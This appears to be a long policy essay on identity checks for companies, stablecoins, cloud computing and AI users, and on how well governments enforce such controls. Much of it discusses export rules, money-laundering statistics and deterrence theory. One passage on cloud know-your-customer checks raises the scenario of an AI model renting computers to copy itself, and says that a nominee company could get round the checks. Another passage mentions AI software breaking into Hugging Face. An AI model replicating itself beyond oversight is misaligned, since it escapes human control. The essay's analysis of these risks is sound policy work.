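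There is a reasonable argument for excluding ITINs. The tax authority issues them so that people without Social Security numbers can pay tax, not as proof of identity. An immigrant could apparently still use a foreign passport. But neither the ITIN ban nor the question about status does much to expose a hidden owner, because a nominee with American citizenship would pass both.

The order lists shell companies and nominee accounts as ways to hide who owns a business. Less than three months later, FinCEN abolished most of the ownership register. The order also warns that criminals and terrorists use small cross-border transfers. In November, FinCEN withdrew a 2020 plan to collect identifying details on many more of these transfers, including those in cryptocurrency, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reported.

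The government is relying more on banks to find hidden owners, but it is also proposing to punish fewer of their mistakes. In April FinCEN proposed that a bank with a properly designed programme against money laundering should face enforcement over it only for a "significant or systemic failure". According to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*, this would probably change little in practice. Banks that spend less time on trivial errors may also catch more serious ones.

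### Stablecoin issuers

Some people will try to avoid banks altogether, for example by using stablecoins, which are digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Anyone who holds the secret key to a digital wallet can spend the coins in it. Software can hold a key as easily as a person can, so stablecoins are an obvious way for an AI agent to pay for things.

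American controls on stablecoin issuers are getting tighter. The GENIUS Act of 2025 told regulators to treat licensed issuers as financial institutions. In June 2026 FinCEN and four banking regulators proposed that these issuers run a customer identification programme, the basic identity check that banks already do. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) invited comments until 21 August. An issuer that cannot reasonably believe it knows who a customer is would need procedures for when to refuse, limit or close an account, or report suspicious activity (Willkie, 2026). Regulators could exempt an issuer or a type of account if the Treasury secretary agreed.

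A stablecoin issuer can only identify people who deal with it directly, typically those who buy new coins or redeem them. In between, a coin may pass through many private wallets whose holders nobody has identified. Identity checks are therefore strongest where coins are exchanged for ordinary money. An AI agent that earns stablecoins and spends them on computing power, without converting them to dollars, might never be checked.

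### Britain and the European Union

Britain at first had the opposite problem to America's. It has published the names of people with significant control over companies since 2016, but for years anyone could form a company online for £12 under an invented name. For example, one company's filings listed a director whose name was Italian for "the chicken thief".

Parliament passed the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act in October 2023. In March 2024, Companies House gained powers to question and reject filings. It opened voluntary identity verification in April 2025, seven months before the compulsory checks began.

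About a tenth of the roughly five million companies on the register, or half a million, had still not complied after the first compulsory year. Many probably belong to people who forgot or have stopped trading, but they also include those of anyone with a reason to avoid the check. The next year will therefore be a better test of British political will than the first, because Companies House will have to pursue or strike off the companies that ignored its reminders. British banks have had no relief like the American one. In September, *UK financial services face AML enforcement, certification confusion double-whammy* (Burt, 2026) reported that financial firms faced both tougher enforcement and confusion over digital identity credentials.

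The EU has focused on making its members apply the same rules. Earlier EU laws on money laundering were directives, which each country wrote into national law differently. Danske Bank's small Estonian branch handled about €200 billion of largely suspicious payments between 2007 and 2015, and afterwards the Danish and Estonian supervisors blamed each other.

In 2024 the EU adopted a rulebook that applies directly in every member state from 10 July 2027. It sets the ownership threshold at 25% and lets the European Commission lower it to 15% or less for riskier kinds of company. Banks will have to update their information on customers at least every five years, and every year for high-risk customers. FinCEN's proposal would set no fixed interval for American banks.

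The EU also created an Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt, which started work in mid-2025. From 2028 it is to directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest cross-border financial groups, while national authorities supervise the rest. The main duties have not begun, so there are no compliance figures to compare with the British ones. The EU could still postpone these duties, as it did with parts of the AI Act.

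In November 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the general public's right to search company ownership registers, finding that it interfered too much with private life. New EU rules give access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering. The old American register protected owners more, since journalists could not search it at all, but its critics still wanted it abolished, which suggests that privacy was not their only objection.

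### Why Washington treated companies and AI models differently

The United States loosened the check on companies as it tightened control of AI models. Bessent announced the end of ownership reporting while he was helping to lead work on the AI framework, so the contrast can't be explained by different officials being in charge.

The number of people affected doesn't explain the outcome either, at least on a simple reading of Olson. On that reading, AI developers should have escaped the rules, because they were few and had a great deal at stake, whereas millions of small firms stood to save perhaps $85 each. But Olson also noticed that a large group can gain a lobby if an organisation already exists for another purpose, such as selling its members insurance. Small businesses have such organisations, and one of them, National Small Business United, brought one of the constitutional cases now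 before the Supreme Court.

The kind of threat probably mattered more, because officials could watch Mythos break into an operating system but could not identify the frauds that a register would have prevented.

Nationality explains much of the rest. The June letter to Anthropic restricted foreigners, the August rule kept reporting requirements only for foreign companies and their foreign owners, and the November proposal lets banks ask about immigration status. But nationality doesn't explain the treatment of GPT-5.6, because the White House limited Americans' access to it too. The AI measures let officials decide each case themselves, which an ownership register does not allow because it applies to everyone in the same way.

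The two policies also work against each other. A foreign laboratory that wants a restricted American model can form a company in Delaware and apply as an American business. Its engineers would still be foreign persons under export law, but the AI developer would see only an American customer, and no government register would list the company's owners.

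## Identity checks on users of AI and cloud computing

A foreign laboratory that forms a Delaware company can use it to rent American computers as well as to apply for American models. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet, have no general duty in the United States to identify their customers. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked providers what they usually collected from a new customer. The common answers were an email address and a payment method, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls.

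### Four things a check can establish

An identity check may establish whether the user is human, who they are, what their nationality is, or why they want the service. Each of these is harder to establish than the one before.

To keep out automated accounts, a forum only needs to confirm that a person is present. Websites used to test this with puzzles that software could not solve, but AI now solves most of them. A live video of a face is better evidence, though a fraudster can pay someone to sit in front of the camera.

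A provider needs to know a customer's identity to ban them permanently or help the police find them. It needs an existing record from someone else, usually a passport or driving licence, and must decide whether the document is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it. A test that only checks whether the customer is human does not detect someone using another person's document.

Export controls depend on nationality, which a genuine identity document may not show. An ordinary American driving licence does not show whether the holder is a citizen, and someone with two passports can present the more convenient one. A company's nationality is harder still to establish, because a firm can be registered in Singapore, run from Shenzhen and have an American director.

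Restrictions on dangerous capabilities depend on the user's purpose, which no document can prove. A request to find flaws in a piece of software may come from its owner or from a thief. A customer who describes their purpose honestly may also change plans later. The provider can ask about the purpose, watch how the customer uses the service, and make a judgement.

### Customer checks for cloud providers

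Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make cloud providers check their largest customers, much as banks check theirs. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that most developers rent them. Renting also gives the authorities more control than selling, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall a chip after shipping it. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, which they thought would push China to build its own capacity where the US could not monitor it.

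The scheme sets a threshold for the total number of operations a customer buys. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out this total without looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a customer would reach the threshold after about 14 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 58 days. Only a handful of customers bought that much in 2023. Officials would review the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing.

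A customer would have to prove its identity before crossing the threshold. It would supply proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the name, birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of every beneficial owner. The provider would check these details against government registries and ask in general terms what the computing was for. Checking is harder now that FinCEN is deleting its ownership reports on American companies, although cloud providers would have needed permission to search them anyway.

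The provider would then keep records of each large sale or refusal, to help investigators and to prove its own compliance. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a high-risk profile. Grounds for a report would include a sanctions listing, strong ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or an order for far more computing than the leading models of the day required. Reports of such orders could give officials early warning of a jump in AI capability, even when the customer was reputable.

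Checks remain weakest at establishing the customer's purpose. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which is designed to prevent the provider from seeing what the customer is doing. Egan and Heim suggested looking instead at how the customer wants the chips connected, which tends to differ between training a model and running a finished one. This might expose a customer who lied about training, but it would not show what the model was for.

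Customers could also split their orders. After American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers began splitting large transactions into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. A developer could buy 2.8 million chip-hours from each of five cloud providers, train a model at one for a few weeks, and then move it to the next. Training at all five at once would be difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information to detect such splitting, and noted that competition law might hinder this.

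They also thought the checks could stop an AI model from renting computers to copy itself, because every renter would have to be a legitimate legal entity. A nominee willing to front a company would get around that requirement, as with the British director check.

The scheme would not cover most actors empowered by AI. A fraud ring that uses an existing model to write messages needs a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. Egan and Heim set the computing threshold high because checking everyone would burden the industry and give officials more reports than they could handle.

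### The rules governments proposed

On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers. He was concerned about hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators arrived. In October 2023 President Biden added a requirement for cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that might help with hacking.

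The department combined the two in a rule it proposed in January 2024. The rule would require American providers to verify their foreign customers and ensure that foreign companies reselling their services did the same. Although the check would apply only to foreigners, a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking every customer. Anthropic faced the same problem in June 2026.

Critics objected to the rule's scope and the case for it. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that the definition of a cloud service was vague enough to cover virtually any online service that lets users enter information. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that the government had published too little evidence that the checks would work, and that foreign customers might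 stop trusting American providers. This loss of trust is a plausible risk, because foreign customers who dislike the checks can often find a provider elsewhere.

The consultation closed on 29 April 2024. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the department as processing the responses. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but the identity checks came from an order Trump had signed himself.

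#### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress took up the narrower question of whether export law could cover renting a chip as well as buying one. Crowell & Moring's alert *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act, the law Lutnick later relied on against Anthropic.

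Under the bill, remote access occurs when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network from a different location. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) points out that the bill does not specify which items or countries to restrict. The department would decide that later and could cover a wide range of items. The bill contains no identity check, but any restriction based on it would need one, because a provider cannot refuse Chinese companies, for example, without knowing which customers are Chinese.

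An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act stalled in the Senate in 2024. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a new version in December 2025. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the research institute IAPS, warns that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. The Senate had not voted on the bill by the end of July 2026, and in mid-November *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported only that it had passed the House.

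A milder bill followed in June. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Act would let providers voluntarily tell the department about customers they suspected of working for foreign adversaries. The bill would not require providers to investigate their customers.

#### Conditions attached to chip sales

While the bills were pending, the Commerce Department wrote customer checks into individual export licences. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January set conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China, including that the buyer use "rigorous" customer checks to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The department can refuse the next licence if a buyer breaks this condition, but it depends on the buyer, a company in China, to screen customers.

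In November the department went much further. Under the rule set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The companies involved must also investigate their customers, including whether they have any indirect Chinese ownership.

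The rule regulates the chips themselves, so it can cover remote use despite the department's old position that remote use is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, finds that the rule narrows that position without entirely overturning it. If a data centre in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips arrive, the change in how the chips are used requires a licence.

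Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, which many developers used in 2023, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. Running for a year at the speed assumed earlier, they would do about half the work of training GPT-4. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind. It also counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting an order. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

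A data centre in Virginia that buys its chips in the United States exports nothing, so the rule does not seem to apply to it. If so, a Malaysian provider now has a stricter duty to investigate its customers than an American one.

### The will behind these rules

| Measure | Whom the provider would identify | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | All foreign customers of American clouds | No final rule after two years |
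| Chip licence conditions, January 2026 | Remote users of certain chips sold to China | In force, licence by licence |
| Remote Access Security Act | Left to the Commerce Department | Passed the House only |
| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | Nobody; reporting is voluntary | Introduced |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Large customers of overseas data centres, and their owners | In force since 19 November |

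Both measures in force are aimed mainly at China. The government spent more than five years on a general check on foreign customers without finishing it. It was evidently able to act quickly when it wanted to, since it put the November rule into effect before asking for comments.

Part of the difference is that the 2024 proposal would have burdened the big American cloud companies, while most of the new checking falls on data centres in Southeast Asia, which have no representatives in Congress. American chip makers will lose some sales too, but their influence was weak that month. Tang reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*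 suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The scandal seems to have created the kind of brief opportunity that Kingdon described.

Doubts about legal authority may also have slowed the department, but they cannot fully explain the delay, since in June it was willing to stretch the same law to cover Fable.

The 369 House votes for the bill are weaker evidence of political will than they look, because members risk almost nothing by voting for a bill that the Senate may ignore, and this one left every hard choice about whom to restrict to the Commerce Department. Completing the 2024 rule would be better evidence that the government wants to know who rents powerful computers even when China is not involved.

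### How AI developers verify users

AI developers have introduced checks of their own. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves before using some of its most advanced models through its programming interface, which lets other companies' software use a model. Someone from the organisation presents a government identity document from a country OpenAI serves. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for a banned customer to keep coming back under new names. But the document identifies a person, so OpenAI may still not know who owns the organisation.

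In February 2026 OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified users fuller use of its models for security work. The programme uses identity as a proxy for purpose, because an identity check cannot prove that a researcher means well, but someone who has given a real name has more to lose by attacking a hospital. Anthropic relied on reputation to choose the first organisations to receive Mythos, which works for well-known companies but excludes talented people it has not heard of.

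Nationality has proved harder to check. Since September 2025 Anthropic's terms have excluded companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from places it does not serve, such as China. American banks check for owners with stakes of 25% or more, so a Chinese firm's 40% stake in a company would appear in a bank's checks but would not exclude the company under Anthropic's ownership rule. Enforcing even Anthropic's higher limit means tracing ownership through chains of shell companies.

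American developers introduced these checks although no general federal law required them, and the EU's AI Act does not oblige developers to identify their users either. Export and sanctions law can indirectly require checks, because developers must know who their customers are to avoid serving prohibited ones. Since January 2023, China has required providers of services that generate or alter text, images or sound to verify users' real identities. Providers often do this through a mobile number, which Chinese operators issue only against an identity document. The authorities can therefore trace users who criticise the government as well as those who break the law.

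### Government digital credentials

Many online checks rely on a photograph of an identity document, which AI can forge. A digitally signed credential is much harder to fake. For a mobile driving licence, the licensing authority writes the holder's details into a file, signs it with a secret key and sends it to the holder's phone. When a bank asks for the licence, the holder chooses which details to release, and the bank uses the authority's public key to test the signature. The test fails if a forger has changed even one letter. The holder can also prove that they are over 18 without giving a birth date or address.

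In 2026, American guidance allowed banks to accept mobile driving licences and other government credentials when identifying customers. This makes it easier to establish who is applying, but most American licences do not show citizenship, so they would not have helped Anthropic comply with Lutnick's letter.

European credentials will carry more information. A 2024 law gave EU member states until the end of 2026 to offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app whose core data includes the holder's nationality. The EU followed with draft identity standards in October 2026, which it may still revise. A wallet could prove that a student in Boston is French, but it could not rule out that she has American permanent residence, which would make her a domestic user under export law.

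A signature also does not stop people from lending their credentials, since a nominee who will sign company papers for a fee will probably unlock a phone for a fee too.

### Objections to wider checks

Every company that collects passports becomes another place they can be stolen from. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers who broke into a contractor's system might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Discord had collected many of them to settle disputes about users' ages. A provider can reduce the risk by deleting documents after the check, or by accepting a credential that discloses only the information the provider needs.

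Deleting identity records makes the checks less useful to investigators. Trump's 2021 order told the Commerce Department to require secure records and limits on who could see them, which reduces the risk, but the files still exist. The conflict is mild for Egan and Heim's scheme, which involves a few dozen corporate files. It is much worse for a chatbot that checks every user, because millions of passports are harder to guard.

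Checks also shut out people who have no identity documents. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Others have genuine documents that the provider does not accept because of the country that issued them. For cloud computing, checking only customers who rent very large amounts avoids this problem, because people without documents are unlikely to rent 10,000 chips. That does not help a refugee who wants to use an advanced model to start a business. Developers could let a university or charity vouch for such people, but they would then depend on how carefully that organization checked.

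The hardest objection to answer is that people can run open-weight models on their own machines, where no provider checks who they are. A small model needs only a good laptop. Large models need expensive servers, and anyone who wants to run thousands of copies will probably have to rent them, so checks on cloud customers could still limit the scale of an attack. Identity checks on users of closed models, like reviews of those models before release, can only delay misuse until open models catch up, and the best open models are now some months behind.

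Some dangerous models need very little computing. Egan and Heim acknowledged that researchers had already raised concerns about small, specialised models that could help design biochemical weapons, and that their own threshold would miss such models. They left those models to other safeguards, which could include screening DNA orders.

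## Whether governments can enforce the controls they adopt

Identity checks produce records that somebody has to read. FinCEN received nearly 29 million filings from banks and other businesses in fiscal year 2025, when it had the equivalent of 259 full-time staff, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. To read every filing, each of the 259, including the lawyers and technicians, would have had to finish about 70 an hour for 1,600 hours. FinCEN instead keeps the filings in a database for the police to search, so most of them matter only if an investigator searches for them.

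### What state capacity consists of

In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two meanings of state power. Despotic power is what rulers can do without negotiating with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. A medieval king could have a courtier beheaded but could not tax every peasant's income. The American government faced a similar limit in June 2026, when it could get two AI models switched off within hours but could not get their users sorted by nationality.

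In *Pillars of Prosperity* (2011), the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson treat state capacity as an investment, arguing that a government builds courts and tax offices when it expects to stay in power long enough to use them, or when it needs them for something most citizens want, such as defence. If they are right, a shortage of capacity today partly reflects a lack of will some years ago. A government that lets its inspectors go may be unable to enforce a rule two years later, even if it wants to.

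To enforce a control, a government needs staff with the skill to investigate, information about who has done what, and legal authority to demand documents, refuse permission and punish. It also needs reach, which is the ability to act where the offender or the offender's money is.

Enforcement takes legal authority, skilled staff and information, and having plenty of one does little to make up for a lack of another. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has legal authority over American chips anywhere in the world, but in mid-2026 it had only 25 enforcement officers stationed abroad. FinCEN has ample authority over American banks, but deleting its company ownership reports will leave it with less information. The UK AI Security Institute has skilled testers but no legal power to stop a model's release.

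### When a penalty deters

No agency catches more than a fraction of violators, so enforcement works largely by discouraging people from trying. The economist Gary Becker set out the condition for this in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose a violation brings a gain *g*, the chance of punishment is *p* and the penalty is *F*. The penalty deters a person who cares only about money if

*g* < *p* × *F*

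If a false company registration is worth £10,000 and the penalty is £200,000, the chance of punishment must exceed 5% to deter it. Becker pointed out that a government can employ fewer inspectors if it raises the fine. With a £2 million fine, a chance of just over 0.5% is enough.

This only works if the offender can pay. A shell company with £100 in its account loses £100, however large the fine, unless investigators can find its owner. An offender in a country that will not extradite him faces a *p* close to zero. A terrorist may not care about the penalty. Becker's condition also assumes that people know their chance of being caught, but most have only a vague idea, and criminologists generally find that this chance deters more than the severity of the sentence. Finally, the condition applies only to things people choose to do. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have chosen to attack Hugging Face,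 so a penalty could only have encouraged the company to build its tests more carefully.

AI makes deterrence harder by removing a cost that used to discourage offenders. Suppose a fraudulent application succeeds once in a hundred attempts and pays £1,000, an average of £10 per attempt. If each attempt takes £15 of labour, fraud isn't worth trying, even without any policing. If AI prepares each application for 10p, the fraudster makes an average of £9.90 per attempt. If the most the authorities can recover is £500, they have to punish about one attempt in fifty to make fraud unprofitable.

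Money-laundering controls are meant to reduce the gain from crime by making stolen money harder to use. *To Launder or Not to Launder* (Haak, 2025) models a criminal's decision whether to launder and includes the value of dirty money that he spends or invests directly. If dirty money is worth 80% as much to him as clean money, even perfect controls would reduce his gain by only a fifth.

### Why screening takes so many people

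Suppose a registry receives 10 million applications a year and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, are abusive. Its software flags 95% of the abusive applications and 1% of the honest ones. That gives 9,500 correct flags and 99,900 false ones, so only about 9% of the flagged applications are abusive. Honest applications outnumber abusive ones by 999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate among them produces most of the flags.

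If each flag takes a reviewer half an hour and each reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, the registry needs about 34 reviewers. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| | Flags | Genuine | Reviewers | Abusive applications missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 109,400 | 9% | 34 | 500 |
| AI multiplies all applications by ten | 1,094,000 | 9% | 342 | 5,000 |
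| AI multiplies only abusive ones by ten | 194,900 | 49% | 61 | 5,000 |
| Better forgeries, so software flags only half the abuse | 104,900 | 5% | 33 | 5,000 |
| Better software, which flags only 0.1% of honest applicants | 19,490 | 49% | 6 | 500 |

A registry that cannot hire 300 more people has to review flags faster or raise fewer of them. If its 34 reviewers had to clear ten times as many flags, they would have three minutes for each one.

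With better forgeries, the number of flags falls slightly, but the number of abusive applications that get through rises from 500 to 5,000. Managers who judged the registry by its backlog would think things had improved.

Reducing false flags saves the most labour. With the better software, the registry could handle ten times as many applications with 61 reviewers. But the calculation assumes that the reviewers are always right, and a reviewer who spends half an hour on a good forgery may do no better than the software.

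### The shell-company experiment

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether corporate service providers, businesses that set up shell companies for clients, check who their clients are. International standards require that investigators be able to trace a shell company to its real owner, so a provider should ask for proof of identity.

*Global Shell Games* (Sharman 2014) describes how researchers invented 21 international consultants and sent thousands of emails in their names. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. The researchers varied the rest at random. Some consultants looked harmless, while others seemed likely to be corrupt officials or terrorist financiers. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and some offered extra money to skip the paperwork.

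In the first round, in 2010 and 2011, researchers sent 7,146 emails to 3,773 providers in more than 170 jurisdictions (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*). About 60% of the emails got no answer. Of the 2,781 replies, 616, or 22%, offered a company without asking for identity documents.

Rich countries did worse than tax havens at preventing the sale of untraceable companies. The researchers calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, more than 25 providers in offshore financial centres before one offered such a company, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the OECD, whose members had done most to write the rules. Most American providers ignored the researchers' emails, but 274 of the 660 that replied asked for no identification. Offshore centres had been under pressure from FATF and the United States for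 years, which probably explains their better record. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) also found that providers in tax havens responded to reminders about international law.

Sharman found almost no link between a country's FATF grade on company ownership and how its providers behaved. Findley and colleagues compared a broader index of countries' laws with the results of the first round and found a somewhat stronger link, with differences in the law accounting for about 17% of the variation in compliance. The United States was the most prominent country whose providers fell well short of its laws.

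Providers were warier of possible terrorists, but otherwise they treated risky and harmless customers surprisingly alike. The authorities want providers to focus their checks on risky customers, but most of these providers were evidently following a routine.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. The share that produced an offer with no identity check rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that drew a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. But refusals also rose, from 10.5% to 14.5%. The second round used a larger and differently assembled list of providers, so the team drew only tentative conclusions. Still, there was no sign that a decade of new rules had helped. Many of those rules created ownership registers that, like Britain's at the time, accepted whatever companies reported.

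The experiment measured offers rather than completed sales, so it would understate compliance if some providers asked for a passport before completing the order. It also counted providers that did not reply as compliant, though some might simply have been busy.

A criminal needs only one careless provider, and AI makes it easier to find one. If 4% of approaches produce an untraceable company and the approaches are independent, a criminal who sends a hundred emails has a 98% chance of getting at least one. Writing a hundred convincing emails and following up the replies used to take a person days, but software can now do it in minutes, so a provider industry that is 96% compliant offers little protection.

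### How much criminal money the controls catch

The best-known estimate, from the policy researcher Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), is that money-laundering controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) gives the calculation: authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money each year, and compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion.

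Pol warned that the data are poor and the findings cannot be definitive. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, report higher estimates, 0.2% from the United Nations and 1.1% from Europol, the EU's police agency. All these estimates are tiny, but they differ by roughly a factor of ten because nobody can observe the total amount of criminal money.

A more basic objection is that seizures do not measure deterrence. If controls cut criminals' income from $6 trillion to $3 trillion, the authorities might still seize only 0.1% of what remained. But there is little sign of such deterrence. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (2026), a review in the International Monetary Fund's *F&D Magazine*, puts illicit finance at roughly 2% to 5% of the world economy, in line with estimates that go back decades.

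The controls also have purposes other than seizure. Judge and Kashyap cite a survey of more than 5,000 staff at six American law enforcement agencies, in which 72% of respondents had used bank reports in existing investigations. Judge and Kashyap are also confident that the system deters some crime. Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter, who reviewed the research in 2025, found no evidence that the system deters laundering but agreed that it helps investigators build cases, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025).

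The evidence seems to fit Nazzari and Reuter's view better. Bank checks are fairly good at creating a trail for the police to follow but poor at keeping criminals out. A trail helps against a fraud ring, because the police can arrest its members before the next fraud, but it helps much less against someone who needs a bank account only once, to buy the materials for an attack.

### Enforcement through private gatekeepers

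A *private gatekeeper* is a company, such as a bank, that the state requires to check its own customers. Thousands of companies then do inspection work that the state doesn't pay for. Judge and Kashyap cite a survey estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, more than a thousand times FinCEN's annual budget.

A bank, unlike an inspector, profits from the customers it is supposed to turn away. A summary on the Global Anticorruption Blog reports that nearly every large American and Western European bank has paid fines over money laundering, and that many of the violations involved the board. Research on share prices finds that fines either have no effect or raise the bank's share price, perhaps because investors are relieved that the case is over or had expected worse.

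Greed does not explain everything, however. In a companion to the shell-company experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies and used them to ask for accounts at all the world's internationally connected banks. The banks barely distinguished companies that posed a high risk of corruption or terrorist financing from innocuous ones. The amount of money the company offered to deposit made just as little difference, though a profit-seeking bank should have cared about it. *Banking bad?* suggests that habit may be a better explanation, with staff following a standard procedure whoever the customer is.

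#### Why banks report too much

A bank that suspects a customer must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. It risks a penalty if it misses a criminal but risks almost nothing by reporting an innocent person, and American law protects it from being sued over the report.

Suppose a report costs a bank $50 to prepare. If the customer is a criminal and the bank stays silent, there is a 1% chance that regulators will find out and fine it $5 million, an expected loss of $50,000. The bank saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of being a criminal is above $50 ÷ $50,000, or 0.1%, so it will report people it considers almost 99.9% likely to be innocent. If AI reduces the cost of a report to 50 cents, the threshold falls to 0.001%.

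In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts showed that raising fines can leave investigators with less useful information, because banks respond by reporting nearly everything. As one remedy, he considered charging banks a fee for each report to discourage them from filing the weakest.

The number of reports has grown, as the theory predicts. American institutions filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996, 1.7 million in 2014 and 3.6 million in 2022. Judge and Kashyap caution that the available data cannot separate defensive reporting from growth in fraud or from better detection. The law also began to cover more kinds of business during that period.

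Banks can also protect themselves by refusing whole groups of customers. Nazzari and Reuter note that banks have cut ties with some of the poorest countries, and that South Sudan has trouble getting international finance as a result. A bank loses little by refusing a small charity there, and avoids working out whether the charity is honest.

Tighter checks on banks also push criminals towards businesses that face fewer checks. FinCEN leaves the tax authority to supervise money transmitters and similar firms, and Judge and Kashyap report that this supervision is far from effective. If cloud providers become gatekeepers too, they will have the same reasons as banks to over-report, which is one argument for Egan and Heim's proposal to limit reports to customers who match a defined high-risk profile. AI developers present a further difficulty as gatekeepers because the danger can come from their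 own software, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in.

### Staff and money at five agencies

Private gatekeepers need supervision, and the public agencies that supervise them or test AI models vary widely in size and power.

| Agency | Resources | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| FinCEN | 259 full-time equivalents in 2025; $185 million for 2026 | Records and reports from financial firms |
| BIS | 585 funded positions in 2024; about $235 million for 2026 | Licences for controlled exports |
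| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Up to $10 million for 2026 | Nothing; developers submit models by agreement |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, paid from the European Commission's budget | Information and model access from developers, with fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | Nothing; developers submit models by agreement |

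BIS has the widest gap between its duties and its staff. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the bureau's funded positions grew from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but the bureau has had difficulty filling them. A Bloomberg analysis, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing*, found that the bureau had lost 101 employees, or 19%, since 2024. Turnover was nearly 20% among the staff who write rules and review licences, so the bureau also lost expertise. According to the same story, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, insisted on personally examining nearly every licence application, a bottleneck that hiring more reviewers would not remove. In July a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) complained that licence approvals had slowed to a trickle.

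Kessler described his agency differently in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), telling a House committee that penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The increase suggests a stronger will to punish, but a few large cases can account for most of such a total. Three settlements he listed, with Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch, were worth about $383 million together. Large companies like these have assets to lose and are easy to find, so Becker's condition works well on them. A smuggler who dissolves his company after each shipment is harder to punish, although Kessler also mentioned indictments over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. In November, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reported allegations from former officials that the department had failed to act on evidence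 of smuggling.

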